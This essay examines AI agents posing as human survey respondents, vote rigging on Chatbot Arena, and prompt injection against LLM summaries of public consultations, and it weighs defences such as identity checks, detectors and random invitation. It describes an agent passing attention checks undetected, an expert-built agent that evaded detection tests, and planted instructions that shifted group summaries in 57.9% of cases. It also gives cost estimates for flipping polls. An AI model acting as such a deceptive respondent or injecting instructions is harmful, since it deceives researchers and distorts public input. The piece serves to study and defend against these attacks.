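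Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each, with a new invented person every time. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Its other answers were also consistent with each other. For example, it gave higher rents for people with higher incomes. However, it named 74.8% of US state capitals, and Westwood suggests that such superhuman accuracy could help to expose agents.

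A single added instruction also changed the agent's answers. When Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. A sample made up entirely of such agents would look absurd, but a few are enough to change a poll. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead.

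If a poll of n people shows a lead of a (as a fraction of n), adding slightly more than n × a respondents to the losing side reverses the result. Suppose 1,000 people on a panel vote 52% to 48% against letting chatbots give medical advice. The lead is 40 people, so 41 agents voting in favor would reverse it. Westwood put the cost of one completed survey at about 5 cents, so 41 would cost about $2, plus whatever it takes to get the accounts onto the panel.

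The study won a prize from the journal that published it, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), and the press reported it as the end of trustworthy surveys. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* quotes Westwood as saying that "we can no longer trust" responses to come from real people. His experiments support a narrower claim. To save time, he had the model generate most of the answers without the software that imitates a person typing and moving a mouse, so the 99.8% measures how well it answered the questions. He demonstrated the whole process on a survey website, but did not try to enrol agents on a commercial panel and keep them there.

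### What the panel companies replied

The panel companies focused on that gap. CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* states that the company reviewed 300 million surveys in a year and found no confirmed case of such an agent. One of its panels requires a government identity document and a matching selfie before anyone can take a survey. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) states that the company's participants need a US mobile number from a paid carrier, and that the company checks their details against public records such as the voter file.

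CloudResearch's count of zero is weak evidence, because a company can't count agents that its tools fail to recognise, and it was advertising those tools on the same page. The identity checks are a better answer, since they make it difficult to enrol 41 invented people. But Westwood notes that an identity check at the start doesn't guarantee that a human completes the survey. A real person can enrol with their own passport and then let an agent answer, much as Idena's members passed its tests and handed over their accounts.

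Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accused him of running together people who use a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that live undetected on a panel for months. He had demonstrated the second, they argued, and drawn conclusions about the third. That is fair. They were less fair in complaining that he had withheld his code, because his manuscript states that he published the code for the analysis and kept back only the scripts that submit answers to survey websites. (The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

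Prolific then paid for a test of its own. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged as probably AI fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks. The flagged responses were poor, whereas real chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure of quality, so the researchers thought the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), Prolific's chief executive called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now.

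Prolific's detector identified all 125 surveys that agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 from humans. The 125 came from only five agents run 25 times each, and Prolific had built one of them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch agents designed to avoid detection. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, objected that outsiders could not test the detector.

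### Independent tests on seven platforms

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often real people fail AI-detection tests, which most vendors had not done. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several kinds of agent. Some tests were useless because agents passed them, and others because more than 16% of the humans failed. The researchers kept five, including one that analysed typing. They then surveyed people on seven online platforms and flagged anyone who failed any of the five. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed by that standard.

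The last column of the table is calculated from their figures with the formula for recovering the true share of fakes, using a false flag rate of 2.4% and assuming that the tests catch every agent.

| Platform | People surveyed | Failed at least one test | Estimated share after removing false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
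| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk sample | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The samples are small, and Prolific's rate is not statistically distinguishable from that of the verified humans. The shares are also much higher than the 1% in Prolific's study, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues' tests also catch real people who look up answers or paste in text, and Prolific's study used only participants with good records. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some others who fail the tests may be people using neither agents nor chatbots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to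 Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and were answering surveys for money.

Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise against them, built an agent that always passed the four tests it faced. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. The researchers concluded that sophisticated agents were unlikely to be on the panels undetected, because nobody could profit from them.

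That reasoning applies to people who want the dollar. Someone who wants to sway the result would pay $6.23 per agent, or about $255 for the 41 agents in the medical advice example. They would still need panel accounts and advance knowledge of the tests, so the researchers sensibly recommend varying the tests from one survey to the next. The cost will probably fall as well. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes running agents through a survey with 18 detection checks and makes the argument in its title.

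The most important finding for public input on AI is that removing suspect responses changed how tolerant of AI the Mechanical Turk sample seemed. At the end of the survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Ratings averaged 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. The full Mechanical Turk sample seemed far more tolerant of AI than the people interviewed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

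They took this as a sign that AI agents had distorted the result, which is probably right for much of the Mechanical Turk data. But real people who paste answers from a chatbot will also tend to find doing so acceptable. If some of the flagged respondents were real people, removing them discarded genuine opinions along with the fake ones. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, observe that an agent can discuss shampoo fluently without ever having used any. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer to a question about chatbots has at least used one.

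### Votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena doesn't pay its voters, but companies gain publicity when their models rise in its ranking, so the people tempted to cheat have money.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated cheating on about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could move a model up the ranking. In the same month, Yangsibo Huang and other researchers, working with the site's developers, found that about 1,000 votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of the system with no defences. Both results come from simulations and don't show that anyone cheated on the real site.

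So few votes can matter because neighbouring models have nearly equal scores. The ranking uses a scale on which a model's chance of beating a rival is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in points. A lead of five points gives a 50.7% chance of winning. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes against opponents of equal strength and has won half. About 150 extra wins would raise its share to 50.7% and its score by about five points, which can be enough to pass a neighbour. The 1.7 million votes offer little protection, because they are spread over many models.

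The site already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and software that looked for suspicious voters. After the researchers' work, the developers began adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Logins are more useful because the site can limit the votes from each account and remove them all if the account turns out to be fraudulent. reCAPTCHA offers weak protection, as Sivakorn and Gottlieb showed. Neither defence shows that a person holds only one account, and people who recognise the style of their employer's model can still sincerely vote for it. Publishing a margin of error for each rank, and treating models within that margin as tied, would reduce the reward for small-scale cheating.

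### A filter that bars talk of AI

Some organisers now have a language model read everybody's comments and write a statement the group can accept. A participant can try to control that statement by writing instructions to the model instead of an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested a defence against this on answers that groups of about five people in Britain wrote in 2023 to questions such as whether to raise the state pension age.

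A researcher replaced one opinion in each group with a planted instruction. With the main model he tested, this changed the position of the group statement (for, against or unclear) in 57.9% of cases. Statements were most vulnerable when the group was evenly divided, which is also when a public body most needs an accurate summary.

Gudiño-Rosero's defence first uses GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, to check each contribution separately against a written policy, and replaces any that break it with "Opinion Deleted". This filter caught 99.31% of the planted texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions, but it reduced the share of changed statements only to 47.7%. The share fell to 20.2% after he also had software restate each opinion as a position with reasons, and retrained the summarising model to count the positions before writing.

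The complete system has a drawback when nobody cheats, because it changed the position of about 15% of group statements compared with the ordinary model. Not all of these changes are mistakes, since the retrained model follows the majority more closely. The filter can't have caused them, because it had deleted no genuine opinions.

The filter's policy contains this rule for participants: "Do not mention AI, prompts, or any technical process involved in the system." Another rule bars any reference to the AI assistant. No participant saw these rules, because Gudiño-Rosero ran the filter on old answers. The rules did little harm, since people answering a question about pensions or plastic bags have no reason to mention AI. One question, on algorithms in hiring, might have prompted a few to do so.

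In a consultation about AI, "I don't want AI deciding my benefits claim" breaks the rule if the rule is read literally. The model might still allow the comment, because other parts of the policy permit strong political arguments and the rule may have been meant to cover only the AI that runs the discussion. But even that narrower reading would prohibit "I object to a machine summarising what I say here", which is a reasonable thing to tell a public body that is asking about AI. It could also prohibit "please make sure the summary mentions deaf people".

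Suppose a council asks 1,000 residents whether it should use AI to sort benefit claims, and 600 are against and 400 in favour. Many opponents also dislike the AI that is reading their answers, so 40% of all opponents mention it, compared with 5% of supporters. If the filter deletes every answer that mentions it, it removes 240 opponents and 20 supporters. That leaves 360 against and 380 in favour, so a proposal with 40% support appears to have 51%. The filter's error rate of zero on the British answers would not have revealed this problem.

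An organiser can avoid most of this by changing the rule to cover only text that instructs the software to alter, ignore or replace other people's views. People may then say what they like about AI. The software should withhold flagged answers from the summarising model and send them to a member of staff, who can easily tell whether a resident is complaining or cheating. Gudiño-Rosero himself warns that attackers will study any published detector, so the filter also needs fresh tests, which should use answers about AI if the consultation is about AI.

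### Companies on both sides of the check

OpenAI provided both the filter and the model in Westwood's agent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World's iris scans. Several other companies have more than one role.

| Company | Its part in the problem | Its part in the checks | Its part in public input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Makes models that can pose as people | Supplies the model used in the filter; Altman co-founded World | Surveyed the public in 2025 |
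| Google | Makes models that can pose as people | Sells reCAPTCHA and Fraud Defense | Its AI laboratory ran the 2023 British experiment |
| Anthropic | Makes models that can pose as people | None described here | Ran the 2023 exercise with a panel |
| Prolific | Built a test agent | Sells bot and AI-text checks | Supplies participants |

These overlaps matter even if nobody acts dishonestly. Better chatbots increase demand for proof of personhood, so Altman could gain from both. *Personhood credentials*, the most influential paper in favour of such schemes, had two lead authors who worked at OpenAI when it appeared, though it doesn't recommend World over other issuers and covers the risks candidly. A company that surveys the public on its own rules also chooses the questions, the panel and the screening, and each choice can make the answers more favourable to the company.

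Altman has presented World as a way to tell people from machines online, which somebody would have to provide even if OpenAI didn't exist. Anyone can test OpenAI's filter. CloudResearch argues that its staff can defend surveys because they build agents to attack their own platforms. Bradley points to Prolific's guarantee to refund customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent.

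These answers are partly convincing. People who build agents understand them, and Zhang and colleagues' independent test supported Prolific's claim to have relatively few agents among its participants. But the refund covers only detected agents, and customers can't easily judge how many go undetected. An AI company that consults the public could deal with the conflict by hiring an outside body to choose the panel and the checks, letting it audit a sample, and publishing that body's report whatever it finds. The company should also never require participants to be scanned by its chief executive's other company.

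### Would people who are wary of AI refuse a scan?

In a 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. If these people are also more likely to refuse biometric checks, a consultation that requires them will make the public seem more enthusiastic about AI than it is. For example, if 30% of the concerned half refuse a face scan and 10% of the other half do, concerned people fall from 50% of those invited to 44% of participants.

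No study seems to have directly measured whether identity checks in a consultation deter people who are wary of AI more than people who are enthusiastic about it. The opposite could also happen, since someone alarmed by fake people online may be glad to prove that they are real, while a chatbot enthusiast may dislike handing over a passport. The closest evidence is that some people abandoned the GSA's face-matching study and others gave up on CAPTCHAs, but nobody asked them about AI.

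The missing evidence already matters because several panels ask for identity documents or selfies at enrolment. People who refuse never appear in the panels' surveys, including those about AI, and weighting the results by age and income doesn't correct for their absence. An organiser could test the effect of a face scan cheaply by sending 4,000 invitations and requiring the scan in half of them. If the two groups of participants answer the same questions about AI differently, the scan is changing who takes part.

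### Inviting people at random

An organiser can choose whom to ask, rather than let anyone take part and then search for fakes. Taiwan's digital ministry did this in March 2024 for an assembly on how to keep online information trustworthy, including what to do about scam advertisements made with AI. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen mobile numbers, selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population, and had them talk in small groups by video. Participants backed measures such as making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement, and parliament passed a law with similar duties that summer.

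Random invitation limits cheating because a cheat can't choose to take part. Suppose Taiwan has 30 million active numbers, one in 150 gets a message, and a cheat controls 1,500 numbers. On an open form that allows one response per number, he could submit 1,500 responses. In the assembly, he would expect ten invitations. If he accepts them all and 1% of ordinary recipients volunteer, he would have ten of about 2,010 volunteers and could expect roughly two of the 450 seats. To expect a tenth of the seats, he would need about 33,000 numbers. He would also have to put a convincing person on each video call. Westwood recommends similar methods for surveys and thinks that polls drawn from postal addresses are probably immune to agents.

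Invitations protect better against fraud when more honest people accept them. A cheat accepts every invitation, so if only 1% of other recipients accept, each number he controls carries as much weight as 100 ordinary ones. If 200,000 honest people are invited, a cheat's ten names compete with 2,000 volunteers at that rate, but with 100,000 if half accept. Reminders, payment and a recognisable sender raise the acceptance rate, so they protect against fraud as well as making the group more typical.

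Inviting people by text message introduces biases. A person with two phones is twice as likely to be invited, and someone without a phone can't be. Several thousand people volunteered in Taiwan, but over 95% of those invited did not, and the volunteers presumably had more free time, more interest in the subject and more trust in the government. Choosing a group with the right mix of ages and regions doesn't correct for these differences. An unexpected text inviting someone to discuss scams also looks much like a scam, although the ministry used an official government number. People who are wary of AI might be less willing to join a video discussion run by software, so an organiser should ask volunteers about AI before the selection and compare their answers with a good national survey.

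Sending the messages costs less than staff, briefing materials and payments to participants. At an assumed 3 US cents each, 200,000 messages would cost $6,000, or about $13 for each person who took part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that traditional deliberative polls, which also need trained facilitators and a venue, seldom exceed a few hundred people, and that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200. Taiwan saved money by meeting online.

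Even a perfectly random group of 450 has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so it can't settle a close question. It will also miss almost everyone with rare knowledge. A nurse who has watched a diagnostic AI fail on dark skin has about a one in 150 chance of being texted an invitation, and would then still have to be selected. An agency consulting on medical AI therefore also needs an open call, with light checks, where she can send her evidence. The agency can calculate its percentages from the invited group only, which removes most of the reason to flood the open call.
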